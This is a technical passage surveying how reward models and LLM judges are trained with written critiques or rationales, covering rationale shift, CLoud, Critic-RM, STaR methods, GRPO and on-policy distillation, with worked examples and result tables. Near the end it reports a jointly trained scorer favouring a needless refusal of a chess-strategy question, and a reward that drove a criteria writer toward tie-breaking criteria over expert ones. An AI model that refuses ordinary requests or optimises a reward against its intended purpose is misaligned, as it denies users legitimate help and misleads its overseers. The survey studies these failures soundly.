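The Bradley-Terry loss has no maximum, so the bound applies instead to a measure such as the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, for which L is 1. Two models almost never write the same paragraph word for word, so the distance between their full critiques is close to 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful. It becomes informative if the head responds only to certain features of a critique, such as whether it mentions a particular flaw, because then only the difference in those features counts.

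### A critic that misses most flaws

Suppose 20% of the responses that contain a calculation get it wrong. The reference critic points out the mistake in 95% of these cases, and the scorer's own critic does so in 30%. Neither objects to a correct calculation. For 1,000 responses that contain a calculation, the head would receive the following.

| | Reference critic | Scorer's own critic |
|---|---|---|
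| Wrong, and the critique mentions it | 190 | 60 |
| Wrong, and the critique does not mention it | 10 | 140 |
| Right, and the critique raises no objection | 800 | 800 |
| Risk of a mistake when the critique mentions none | 10/810 = 1.2% | 140/940 = 14.9% |

A head trained on the reference critiques learns to assign a risk of 1.2% to a critique without an objection. For such critiques written by its own model, the true risk is 14.9%, about twelve times as high.

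If the head outputs the probability that the calculation is wrong, and its loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the correct label, its average loss is 0.05 in training and 0.63 in use. A head that ignored the critiques and always answered 20% would have a loss of 0.50, so in use the critiques do more harm than good, as they seem to have done in three columns of the ablation. Training on the scorer's own critiques lowers the loss in use to 0.40.

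That improvement comes entirely from better estimates. Suppose the head must give a yes-or-no verdict on each calculation. When trained on the reference critiques, it misjudges about 1% of responses in training and about 14% in use. This 13-point increase equals the bound, because the two critics differ by 65 points on the 20% of responses that are wrong, and 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13. Retraining on the scorer's own critiques does not reduce these errors, because a risk of 14.9% is still below one half and the head accepts the same 140 wrong calculations.

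The better estimate can nevertheless change which response wins a comparison. Suppose a rival response omits the calculation, which lowers its quality by 1 point, whereas a wrong calculation lowers quality by 10. When the critique contains no objections, the head trained on reference critiques estimates an expected loss of 0.12 points from including the calculation, so it scores the response that contains it higher. The retrained head estimates a loss of 1.49 points, so it scores the rival higher. This is the better choice on average, but the retrained head cannot use the critiques to distinguish the 140 wrong calculations from the 800 right ones.

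### What a self-written critique adds

The critic writes its critique from the prompt and the response, with some randomness in the sampling. Once the prompt and response are known, the critique therefore reveals nothing further about the label:

p(label | x, y, c) = p(label | x, y).

A scorer that could infer everything from the prompt and response would gain nothing from a self-written critique. Such a scorer would also gain nothing from the 405B model's critiques, because that model saw only the prompt and response when it wrote them. But those critiques give a small scorer conclusions it could not reach on its own. A self-written critique, by contrast, comes from nearly the same weights as the score.

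A self-written critique adds computation, since each token takes one more pass through the network. A model that can't check a calculation in one pass may still be able to check it line by line. The critique adds new information only when that information comes from outside the model, for example if the critic runs code, looks something up or has seen the label.

Extra computation helps only if the model uses it well. *Think Twice* reports that JudgeLRM-7B, a small judge that reasons before giving its verdict, averaged 64.3 over three benchmarks, below even the weaker plain reward heads.

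Ankner and colleagues also tested whether it would help to sample up to 16 critiques of each response and average the resulting scores, a method called self-consistency. Best-of-N win rates did not improve, and accuracy rose only in the reasoning category of RewardBench, by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 points for the 70B model. In that category, the 8B model gained consistently only on solutions of one or two sentences. On longer ones, its accuracy fell once it used more than eight critiques.

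The 30% in the example could mean that each new critique has an independent 30% chance of mentioning the mistake. Sixteen critiques would then catch it at least once in 99.7% of cases, and the average score would clearly separate wrong calculations from right ones. It could also mean that the critic always notices the same 30% of mistakes and never the others, so that further samples add nothing. The small gains fit the second reading better but do not prove it, because Ankner and colleagues sampled at a fairly low temperature of 0.5, which makes the critiques resemble one another.

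### When the head can find the flaw itself

The head's input is an internal state that reflects the prompt and the response as well as the critique. If the critique omits a mistake but the state contains some trace of it, the head can learn to use that trace during training.

Suppose a feature of the response, such as a skipped step, appears in 60% of wrong calculations and 10% of right ones, and is unrelated to whether the critic mentions the mistake. Among the 940 responses without an objection from the scorer's own critic, the risk of a wrong calculation is 14.9% overall, 51% with the feature and 7% without it, so the feature is well worth learning. Among the 810 responses without an objection from the reference critic, the risk is only 7% even with the feature.

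Training on self-written critiques therefore encourages the head to rely more on the response itself, and provides 140 examples of unmentioned mistakes per 1,000 responses instead of 10. This only works if the model's internal state distinguishes right calculations from wrong ones. If the internal state doesn't reflect a mistake, neither the critic nor the head can detect it. The head must also learn from preference labels, which don't include reasons.

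An example in Ankner and colleagues' appendix may show a reward head compensating for a bad critique. The problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, and the correct answer is −2. The rejected response makes a sign error and gets −1. The critiques from both CLoud models wrongly marked −1 as correct, yet both heads scored the rejected response below the chosen one. The scores were −0.0149 for the rejected response and 0.0027 for the chosen one at 8B, and 0.0046 and 0.0193 at 70B.

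*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar case, in which the task is to write a function for the least common multiple of two integers. The rejected function does not return the right answer for 4 and 6. In its critique, the scorer described the function as accurate and well structured and complained only that it was inefficient, but the head gave it 0.27, against 0.92 for the correct function. Two examples are too few to tell whether the heads detected the errors or reacted to differences in style between the responses.

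### How well the ablation isolates rationale shift

Ankner and colleagues found in an ablation that training only on the model's own critiques beat training only on reference critiques, and they conclude that training on self-written critiques is essential. Three features of the design make it hard to say how much of the difference is due to rationale shift.

The 405B model wrote the reference critiques and, in a separate step, chose the preferred responses. The critiques therefore did not simply repeat its choices, but the model's preferences influenced both. The reference critiques probably predict these labels better than they would predict human annotators' choices, so a head trained on them can learn to follow them very closely. The accuracy of such a head can drop more when the critic changes. The drop might be smaller with human labels. The 405B model also judged the best-of-16 test,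 so RewardBench, whose labels come from other sources, is the more independent of the two tests.

The ablation also changed the critique generator's training. The version with reference critiques used them in both terms of the joint loss, so its generator trained further on the 405B model's critiques, while the other version's generator trained on its own. As a result, the two reward heads received critiques from different generators at test time. A cleaner experiment would keep one generator fixed and train two heads, one on that generator's critiques and one on the 405B model's.

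Ankner and colleagues did not train any head on a mixture of critiques from both critics, although DAgger keeps its early expert data and Qiu and colleagues replaced only half of their training histories. In the example above, a head trained on equal numbers of critiques from each critic would estimate the risk after a critique without objections as 150/1,750, or 8.6%. This is closer to the true 14.9% than 1.2% is, but still too low. If the head could distinguish the two critics' critiques, it could learn a separate risk for each critic, and mixing might then not reduce its accuracy.

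Training on reference critiques can also work better than the 8B results suggest. *MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter scorer for responses about images and videos. Human annotators ranked the responses and gave their reasons, GPT-4o expanded these reasons into fuller critiques, and the head trained on those critiques. The developers did this to protect the head from poor critiques early in training. In testing, the head read the model's own critiques and ranked 85% of 170 pairs correctly, against 75% for a version trained without critiques. The study did not include a head trained on self-written critiques, which might have done better still.

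### Using the same outside critic throughout

Another way to keep the critic the same in training and in use is to have one outside model write all the critiques. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) did this separately for six critics, with 5,000 human preference pairs. Since each head received critiques from only one critic, differences between the heads mostly reflect how good the critics were.

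The accuracy of reward heads built on the base version of LLaMA-2 7B depended strongly on the quality of the critic. On the reasoning pairs of RewardBench, it was 54.5% without critiques, 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, and 43.1% with critiques by the small LLaMA-2 7B Chat. Training and running a head with the same critic therefore does not guarantee a benefit. The training pairs were chat conversations, and the weak critic may have been misleading in a different way on reasoning problems than on chat.

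Ye and colleagues came close to testing self-written critiques when they built a head on Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model already trained on a large amount of preference data, and gave it critiques written by Command R. Accuracy fell on four of the five test sets. Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo also lowered accuracy on four of the five, so who wrote the critiques cannot fully explain the drop. Critiques may not help much when a model already judges responses well. Several heads in the study scored below 50% on ordinary chat pairs, which is worse than guessing, so 5,000 pairs were probably too few to train them well.

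The benefit also shrank as the training set grew. Critiques by a larger model, Command R+, helped most with 5,000 to 50,000 pairs, and by about 200,000 pairs the heads trained with and without critiques performed similarly. Ye and colleagues estimate that one pair with high-quality critiques is worth about 40 ordinary pairs.

### Filtering self-written critiques with the labels

Yu and colleagues developed Critic-RM, which does not use a stronger teacher. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each response and ends each one with a mark from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues use the preference labels to filter the critiques, keeping a pair only if the chosen response has the higher average mark. The same model then either summarises the ten critiques or rates them and keeps the best two. In the first round of training, the model learns only to write these critiques. In the second round,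 the weight on critique writing falls from 1 to 0.1 while the weight on the reward head rises from 0 to 0.9.

For a fair comparison, Yu and colleagues re-ran the methods of Ye and colleagues and of Ankner and colleagues with the same starting model and preference data. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench for different shares of the data.

| Share of the data | No critiques | Outside critic (Ye and colleagues) | CLoud (Ankner and colleagues) | Critic-RM, summaries | Critic-RM, best two |
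|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| 30% | 83.6 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| 50% | 85.9 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 87.3 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 90.5 |

The re-run is a useful independent check on CLoud, although it did not repeat the ablation. CLoud again beat a head without critiques, but with all the data it led by only 1.2 points, compared with 5.84 originally. Yu and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model and Ankner and colleagues from a base model, which may account for part of the difference. With a tenth of the data the lead was 4.4 points, so it shrank as the data grew, as Ye and colleagues also found. CLoud and the outside critic scored almost the same at every data size. In both methods the critic stays the same or nearly so between training and use, and that consistency may matter more than the choice of critic.

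Critic-RM leads CLoud by 2.0 to 2.9 points with all the data. Filtering appears important, since training on unfiltered critiques gave poor results, especially on hard chat pairs. But the filter also discards pairs whose labels may be wrong, and Yu and colleagues found discarding them improved an ordinary reward head too. Part of Critic-RM's lead may therefore come from cleaner labels.

The filter should also bring back some rationale shift. The head is trained only on critiques of pairs where the critic agreed with the label, but in use there is no label to filter by, so the head also receives the critic's mistakes. In the calculation example, a perfect filter would remove all 140 wrong calculations that the critic missed, and the head would learn that a critique without objections means no risk of a wrong calculation. Critic-RM's actual filter is weaker because it compares average marks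 for pairs of responses.

Better critiques may have made up for this. On CriticBench, which tests whether critiques correctly identify right and wrong reasoning, Critic-RM scored about 88, compared with 81 for the model it started from and 82 for CLoud. Critic-RM was also more accurate on preference data from other sources. On CrossEval, which tests combinations of skills such as coding and tool use, accuracy was 70.1% without critiques, 72.0% for CLoud and up to 74.7% for Critic-RM. On a set of Reddit answers, accuracy was 65.1% for a head without critiques, slightly lower for CLoud at 64.8%, and 67.9% for Critic-RM.

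### Does the score depend on the critique?

A head might learn to ignore the critique and score the response directly. The ablation is indirect evidence that CLoud's heads did not. If they had, training them on different critiques should have made little difference, unless the extra training of the writer also changed the scores. A direct test would keep the prompt and response fixed, change the critique and check whether the score changes.

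*MM-RLHF* reports a test of this kind, in which the head was given human annotations in place of the model's own critiques. Accuracy rose from 85% to 93%, and the share of examples with every pair in the right order rose from 67% to 87%, so the head evidently uses the text it is given. The effect varied widely by task. Accuracy rose from 71% to 100% on short-answer questions but only from 66% to 69% on safety questions. The overall increase does not measure the accuracy lost to rationale shift, because the human annotations not only resembled the critiques the head had trained on but were also more accurate than the model's, and they came from the annotators who had ranked the responses.

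Such a test can mislead if it changes more than the content. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, found that altering a model's written reasoning affected its decisions mostly through format. The presence of reasoning mattered much more than its content. Rewarding the model for depending on its reasoning, without controlling for format, did not improve that dependence. A reward head might likewise change its score when a critique is missing, even if it had not used the critique's content. Replacing the critique with filler of the same length would separate the effect of its content from the effect of its presence.

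The position of an edit also matters. *CRoS* (2026) inserted a single sentence that revealed the answer at different points in a model's reasoning and left everything else unchanged. Across these positions, one common measure of how much the answer depends on the reasoning ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, and another ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. For CLoud, reversing a judgement in the last line of a critique could have a much larger effect than reversing it in the first, because the head computes its score at the end of the text.

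Studies of related scorers offer further controls. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) altered the questions given to reward models that score solutions to problems. Truncating the question barely changed the scores, but changing its numbers changed them considerably, apparently because the solution no longer matched the question. A reversed critique could lower a score in the same way, just by contradicting the response. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) keeps the texts fixed and varies cues irrelevant to their quality, to see whether a judge's ranking and explanation change. *Judging the Justification* (2026) applies five kinds of edit to 2,000 judgements. Two kinds are meant to leave the rationale valid, and the study checks that a separate score for rationale quality falls only after the three harmful kinds.

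A good test of a reward head would combine these controls by comparing, for each response, the score after the original critique with the scores after a second critique by the same model, a harmless rewording of the original, the original with its main judgement reversed, and filler of equal length. If only the reversal moved the score substantially, and in the right direction, the head would be using the critique's content. Ankner and colleagues tested the second critique only as part of an average and did not test the other changes.

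## Training the model that writes the rationales

Ankner and colleagues trained their reward head on external labels, but trained the model that wrote the critiques on its own samples. A generative reward model has no reward head that could compensate for poor rationales. Training a model to write rationales is also harder than training a head, because a preference label does not show what the next sentence of the rationale should have been.

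Developers deal with this in four main ways. First, they can train the scorer to imitate its own rationales that reached the right verdict. Second, they can train it to contrast these with rationales that reached the wrong one. Third, they can train it to imitate rationales written by a stronger model or by a model that was given the label. Fourth, they can let the scorer write its own rationales and correct it with a reward or with a teacher's token probabilities. The table splits the last two into their variants.

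| Method | Author of the rationale and its input | Filter | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-SFT | Scorer; prompt and responses | Verdict must match the label | Kept rationale and verdict | Negative log-probability of the text |
| STaR-DPO | Scorer; prompt and responses | Label sorts samples into right and wrong | Right-verdict text over wrong-verdict text | Contrast of two log-probability ratios |
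| Post-hoc imitation | Any model; prompt, responses and label | None, or a consistency check | Rationale and label | Negative log-probability of the text |
| Imitation of a stronger model | Stronger model; prompt and responses | Verdict must match the label | Kept rationale and verdict | Negative log-probability of the text |
| Reinforcement learning | Scorer; prompt and responses | None | Scorer's own text, weighted by a reward | Policy gradient |
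| On-policy distillation | Scorer; prompt and responses | None, or a gate | Teacher's probabilities for each next token | Kullback-Leibler divergence |

### Imitating rationales that reach the right verdict

Mahan and colleagues adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method in which a language model learns from its own successful solutions. Their simplest version, STaR-SFT (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning), starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and splits the preference data into three equal parts, one for each round of training. In each round, the latest model writes rationales and verdicts for a new part of the data. The researchers then discard samples whose verdict disagrees with the external label and train the model to reproduce the rest.

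Without the filter, the updates from a model's own samples cancel on average. With it, only samples ending in the correct verdict v* contribute. If x stands for the prompt and both responses, the average first update is

Σ_c p(c, v* | x) ∇ log p(c, v* | x) = ∇ Σ_c p(c, v* | x) = ∇ p(v* | x),

which is the direction that makes the correct verdict more likely. Later updates in the same round reuse the same samples, so the model gradually turns to imitating an older version of itself.

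Training on the filtered rationales may still teach the model little about how to reason. Suppose half of a scorer's rationales are careful and reach the right verdict 75% of the time, and the other half are hasty and reach it 60% of the time. Of 1,000 rationales, 675 pass the filter, and 375 of those are careful. A model that imitates the 675 writes careful rationales 56% of the time instead of 50%, and its accuracy rises from 67.5% to 68.3%. The 300 hasty rationales that happened to reach the right verdict count as much in training as the careful ones.

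### Contrasting right and wrong verdicts

STaR-DPO also uses the samples that STaR-SFT throws away. It relies on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. Here both texts judge the same two responses. One has a rationale c⁺ that ends in the right verdict v⁺, and the other has a rationale c⁻ that ends in the wrong verdict v⁻. Leaving out the shared input x, the loss is

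−log σ(β log [p(c⁺, v⁺) / p_ref(c⁺, v⁺)] − β log [p(c⁻, v⁻) / p_ref(c⁻, v⁻)]),

where p_ref is a frozen reference model and β limits how far training can move away from it. Mahan and colleagues set β to 1.

In the example, a careful rationale beats a hasty one in 375 × 200 = 75,000 of the possible pairings and loses in 300 × 125 = 37,500. A model that fits this 2:1 ratio doubles its odds of writing a careful rationale, from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises its accuracy to 70%. Filtering multiplies the odds by only 1.25, the ratio of the two accuracies (0.75/0.60). Contrasting successes with failures helps because hasty rationales are much more common among the failures.

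Mahan and colleagues trained separately on UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions, and UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. The table gives the majority-vote accuracy over 32 samples after each of the three rounds. Its last row shows a version trained on post-hoc rationales.

| Method | Trained and tested on UltraFeedback | Trained on UltraFeedback, tested on RewardBench | Trained and tested on UltraInteract | Trained on UltraInteract, tested on RewardBench |
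|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-SFT | 68.6, 67.7, 67.4 | 77.3, 77.6, 77.1 | 75.0, 79.2, 80.1 | 74.2, 74.5, 72.0 |
| STaR-DPO | 71.3, 73.0, 73.6 | 81.3, 81.9, 82.6 | 86.5, 88.4, 90.2 | 78.0, 79.9, 79.2 |
| Post-hoc imitation | 73.1, 73.6, 73.2 | 75.8, 71.9, 69.5 | 85.1, 88.6, 90.8 | 68.6, 61.4, 58.2 |

STaR-SFT scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, no better than the untrained model's 67.75%. It also made little difference on RewardBench, though that comparison is uncertain because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 75.18% in one place and 77.8% in another. On UltraInteract, however, STaR-SFT raised accuracy from 68.8% to 80.1%. Lucky guesses may be rarer when a verdict depends on checking a proof or a program, which would make the filter more informative.

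STaR-DPO did better in every column. The paper's headline results, 73.9% on UltraFeedback and 81.9% on RewardBench, differ slightly from the third-round figures in the table. The gain was especially clear on RewardBench's safety pairs, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0%, compared with 81.8% for the best scorer that did not reason. Training STaR-DPO on UltraInteract raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs from the untrained model's 76.6% to 87.2%, but lowered it on the other pairs from 78.0% to 75.0%.

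### Why post-hoc rationales are hard to imitate

For the post-hoc version, Mahan and colleagues gave a model the label and asked it to explain why the preferred response was better. They then trained the scorer on these explanations with the same loss as STaR-SFT. The scorer matched STaR-DPO on both training datasets but did worse on RewardBench after every round, ending well below the untrained model.

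Mahan and colleagues suggest that the explanations were off-policy. They hypothesize that the scorer learned to produce such explanations for familiar comparisons, but wrote a different kind of text on new ones and had no practice in judging after writing such text. Their experiment does not isolate this effect, because the post-hoc version also trained with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times that of STaR-SFT. The larger updates alone could have damaged the model's general abilities.

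Another possible cause is that the author of a post-hoc rationale has information that the scorer lacks in use. Let q(c | x, v) be the distribution of rationales written to justify verdict v. The scorer has to produce c from x alone, and the distribution that minimises its loss is the average

p(c | x) = Σ_v P(v | x) · q(c | x, v).

Suppose that, given x, response A has a 70% chance of being better. A scorer that fits the training data perfectly then opens with a case for A 70% of the time and for B 30% of the time. The rest of the rationale and the verdict favor the same response as the opening, because none of the training rationales switch sides.

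Such a scorer makes its choice before it reasons. Its average loss on the sentence that reveals the choice is at least −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.61, which is also the lowest loss a scorer can reach by giving a verdict without a rationale. The loss on the final verdict then falls almost to zero, so a low verdict loss in training doesn't show that the scorer has learned to judge.

Some of Mahan and colleagues' results fit this account. After training on UltraInteract, scorers without rationales also did well on that dataset, at about 94%, but poorly on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, where the best reached 70.8%. After the third round, majority voting left the post-hoc version's RewardBench score at 58.2% but raised STaR-DPO's from 74.4% to 79.2%. Voting cannot help if every rationale for a comparison reaches the same verdict. However, the high learning rate could also have made the model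 overconfident. The scorer without rationales also generalised well to RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback.

### Self-training after two different starts

Mahan and colleagues also tested whether rationales from a stronger model make a better starting point. They had Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4 write the first round's rationales, which they filtered against the labels as usual. The 8B scorer then wrote its own rationales for the other two rounds.

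| Author of the first round's rationales | UltraFeedback, rounds 1 to 3 | RewardBench, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer itself (Llama 3.1 8B) | 68.63, 67.68, 67.38 | 77.34, 77.61, 77.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.50, 70.13, 69.58 | 77.09, 68.78, 63.43 |
| GPT-4 | 62.85, 68.55, 71.73 | 69.58, 75.63, 78.29 |
| GPT-4 in every round (final result only) | 62.60 | 70.52 |

The original table does not number the rounds. But its caption says that only the first iteration uses the outside author, and the 8B model's scores match those in an appendix for iterations one, two and three to within 0.01 points. The sequences therefore show what happened as self-training continued.

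After one round of training on GPT-4's rationales, the scorer did worse than the untrained model on both UltraFeedback and RewardBench. Two more rounds, on its own filtered rationales, raised its score by 8.9 points on UltraFeedback and 8.7 on RewardBench, the best results of any STaR-SFT run on both tests. More training alone probably does not explain the recovery, because a scorer trained on GPT-4's rationales in every round finished with about the same scores as this one had after its first round.

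Self-training made the scorer worse when its first round of training had used rationales from Llama 70B. After that first round, the scorer reached 77.09% on RewardBench, almost the same as after a first round on its own rationales. Two rounds of self-training then lowered its accuracy by 13.7 points. Mahan and colleagues call this "somewhat worse generalization", which understates a fall this large. Chance in the choice of test pairs cannot explain the drop, since the standard error for an accuracy of 77% on 2,985 pairs is about 0.8 points.

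The off-policy hypothesis does not easily explain this result, because the damage came from the scorer's own rationales. UltraFeedback accuracy fell by less than one point over the same two rounds, and the filter checks verdicts only on UltraFeedback comparisons. The scorer may therefore have picked up a habit that usually gives the right verdict there but leads to errors elsewhere. The filter would have let such a habit through, and each round would have strengthened it. This is a guess, since Mahan and colleagues did not examine the rationales for such a habit. They also report only one run for each start, and none that used the 70B model's rationales in every round.

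In both cases, the scorer wrote the text and was trained on its own verdicts, and the label was used only as a filter. DAgger's guarantee does not cover this kind of filtering, so self-training may improve a scorer or make it worse.

### Keeping the label out of the author's prompt

The information problem disappears if the writer of a reference rationale sees only what the scorer will see. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, call this label-blind distillation and use it to train a scorer named ReVeR. Two models write ReVeR's rationale. The first reads the user's instruction and writes a list of criteria. The second judges each response separately against that list, running short Python programs when it needs to count or calculate.

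A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced the training data. It wrote the criteria before seeing any response, then judged the preferred and rejected responses in separate sessions. Liu and Wang consulted the label only after this judging, and kept a comparison if the preferred response had the higher score. They kept 30,310 of 41,388 comparisons. In 74% of the rest, the rejected response scored higher, and in 20% the two responses tied.

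Two 4-billion-parameter models, one for the criteria and one for the judging, then learned to imitate the accepted text. Their average accuracy over eleven sets of comparisons rose from 57.0% before this training to 68.1%, compared with 71.7% for the teacher using a single judgement. Averaging ReVeR's scores over five judgements of each response raised its accuracy to 73.5%.

Some of ReVeR's accuracy comes from its programs. In one comparison, the user wanted the letter p to appear at least 15 times. ReVeR's judge counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other, and chose the correct response in all six runs. A rival scorer that had written the same criterion but could only read the responses chose the wrong one every time. Liu and Wang's main results do not include a version whose teacher knew the label, so they do not show how much hiding the label from the teacher contributed.

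Label-blind distillation does not remove rationale shift, because the small student model still trains on the larger teacher's text. The filter also removes the comparisons that the teacher misjudged. Many of these are probably hard, so the student would train on fewer hard comparisons.

### Checking a post-hoc rationale without the label

Showing the human label to the model that writes the rationales is sometimes worthwhile, because even a strong model often disagrees with people. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) made this argument for scorers of generated images in *RationalRewards*, noting that Gemini 3 Pro disagreed with human preferences in about 30% of cases. They gave a 32-billion-parameter teacher the human preference as a hint and asked it to compare two images on up to four aspects, such as faithfulness to the request and the quality of any text in the picture.

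The teacher then reread each rationale without the hint and chose the better image. Wang and colleagues discarded the rationale if this choice did not match the human preference, and kept about 72% of them. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter student model to write the remaining rationales without seeing the label.

They derive the procedure from a lower bound on the log-probability of the label:

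log p(v | x) ≥ E_q[log p(v | x, c)] − KL(q(c | x, v) ‖ p(c | x)).

The first term is high when the rationale is enough to predict the label, and the consistency check is a rough way of raising it. The second measures how far the student's rationales are from those of an author who knows the label. Imitation reduces this second term, but can't bring it to zero on average as long as the rationales reveal the label and x leaves the label uncertain. In the 70/30 example, imitation can only reduce it to 0.61.

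The method nevertheless worked well. On a benchmark of edited images, the student agreed with human preferences 80.1% of the time, compared with 50.1% for the same model before training and 76.3% for its teacher. A student that learned from the teacher without preference hints scored 62.8%. On a benchmark of images generated from text, the scores were 64.2% with the hints and 57.4% without. Post-hoc rationales therefore do not always generalise badly, which makes the learning rate a more plausible cause of the poor generalisation in Mahan and colleagues' experiment.

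The comparison does not establish that the consistency check caused the gap. Training without hints apparently made no use of the human preference labels, so access to those labels may explain some of the gap. A fairer baseline would have been a student trained without hints on data filtered using the human preferences.

The check is also easy to pass. The template requires the teacher to name a winner for each aspect, and a rationale that names image B as the winner four times will lead any reader to pick B, even if its descriptions are false. The check catches rationales that ignore or contradict the label, but it can't test whether the student could have noticed the stated flaws itself.

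### Reinforcement learning from external labels

The usual reinforcement learning algorithm for judges is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The scorer judges the same comparison several times, each verdict earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, and every token of a sample receives the weight

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If six of eight verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives each right sample a weight of 0.58 and each wrong one a weight of −1.73. If all eight verdicts agree, every weight is zero and the scorer learns nothing from them. GRPO trains on failures as well as successes, as STaR-DPO does, but it takes new samples as the scorer changes. This keeps the training text close to what the scorer writes in use.

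Some developers prefer this method even when reference rationales are available. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had about 40,000 comparisons of answers to questions about images, with long rationales written by GPT. They deleted the rationales because they feared that a scorer trained on them would merely reproduce GPT's criteria, and they trained with GRPO on the preference labels alone. Nine tenths of the reward depended on the verdict and one tenth on the format. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 50.7% to 61.5% on one benchmark for judges and from 71.8% to 74.7% on another.

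In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reinforcement learning on text judges more broadly. They used GRPO to train separate judges for mathematics, code and safety, and tested each on its own field, using 16 sets of comparisons in total. Average accuracy rose from 66.3% to 77.4% for judges trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 63.1% to 75.1% for judges trained from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

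A scorer that improves in one field can get worse in another. The mathematics specialist that started from the DeepSeek model improved from 86.6% to 96.4% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs but fell from 71.9% to 68.9% on safety. A single scorer trained on all three fields averaged 72.7% on the 16 sets, below the specialists' 75.1%. The gap was larger for the models that started from Qwen, at 71.5% against 77.4%.

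Results for published judges also depend heavily on which test sets are used. RRM-7B, another judge trained with reinforcement learning, averages 68.9% on Su and colleagues' 16 sets and 53.2% on the eleven used by Liu and Wang, which put more weight on following detailed instructions. The 32-billion-parameter version reaches 65.8% on those eleven, which is lower than the score of the much smaller ReVeR. A single benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about which training method is better.

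The choice of reward matters too. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic whose comments another model used to repair its solutions to mathematics problems. At first they rewarded the critic only when the repaired answer was correct. Depending on the exact formula, the critic became either too cautious, leaving wrong answers alone, or too aggressive, causing the other model to change right ones. The cautious critic got better at judging correct solutions and worse at judging incorrect ones, while the aggressive critic did the reverse.

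Xi and colleagues solved this by first rewarding the critic directly for judging the original answer correctly, then adding the reward for successful repairs while keeping the first reward. The full method improved a 7-billion-parameter model's performance by 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and by 5.70% on others. The text a model writes can evidently be useful for one purpose without supporting accurate verdicts, so developers who want accuracy have to reward it explicitly.

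Rewarding accurate verdicts can make the written criteria worse. Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's criteria writer further with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 whenever the fixed judge scored the preferred response higher. Average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%. But agreement with criteria written by human experts, measured by a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, fell from 32.1 to 27.0 for chat and from 46.3 to 38.1 for instruction following.

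The reward led training to replace some strict yes-or-no rules, such as "write entirely in Spanish", with graded criteria for general qualities such as accuracy. Strict rules often leave two responses tied, which received no reward, and graded criteria break those ties. On instruction-following prompts, the share of strict rules fell from 66% to 53%.

### Correcting the scorer's own rationale token by token

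A verdict reward gives every token of a rationale the same credit. On-policy distillation is more specific, because the teacher's probabilities give each token its own signal. The teacher does not have to be a larger model. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, use one model in both roles and give it a reference solution only when it acts as teacher. With y* for the solution and c for the student's text, the loss is

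(1/|c|) Σₙ D(p(· | x, y*, c_<n) ‖ p(· | x, c_<n)),

where D measures the difference between two distributions, c_<n is the text before token n, and training changes only the student's side.

On competition mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored higher than one trained with GRPO for the same number of steps. It generated at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, compared with 16,000 for GRPO. GRPO often provided no training signal because all attempts at a problem had the same outcome. Zhao and colleagues had to cap the contribution of individual tokens because differences in style otherwise outweighed differences in mathematics.

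Self-distillation could also be used for a scorer, with the teacher given the preference label in place of the solution. The scorer would then train on its own rationales, which post-hoc imitation does not allow. But the teacher would still have the label and the student would not, so the student could match the teacher's probabilities only on average over the verdicts that seem possible without it.

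Su and colleagues applied on-policy distillation to judges, with the three specialists as teachers. In their method, RM-OPD, the student starts again from the untrained model and writes eight rationales for each comparison. The specialist for that comparison's field then computes the probability it would have given each token. The training signal for a token is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's, limited to between −10 and 10. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is log 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes the token less likely.

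Rationales about mathematics were so long that they made up 63% of all tokens, so Su and colleagues reweighted the three fields to count equally in this signal. They also put written criteria for good judging into the teachers' prompts but not the student's. The criteria are general advice, such as solving the problem before comparing answers, and do not reveal the label.

The table gives average accuracy over the 16 sets.

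| Starting model | Untrained | Reinforcement learning on all fields | RM-OPD | Separate specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.31 | 71.45 | 75.41 | 77.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.08 | 72.72 | 76.06 | 75.11 |

RM-OPD beat joint reinforcement learning by 3 to 4 points, and with the DeepSeek model it also scored above the average of its teachers. In one example, a user asks for the best way to destroy an opponent in chess. The jointly trained scorer treated "destroy" as a sign of harmful intent and chose a refusal, while RM-OPD's student chose the response with advice on strategy.

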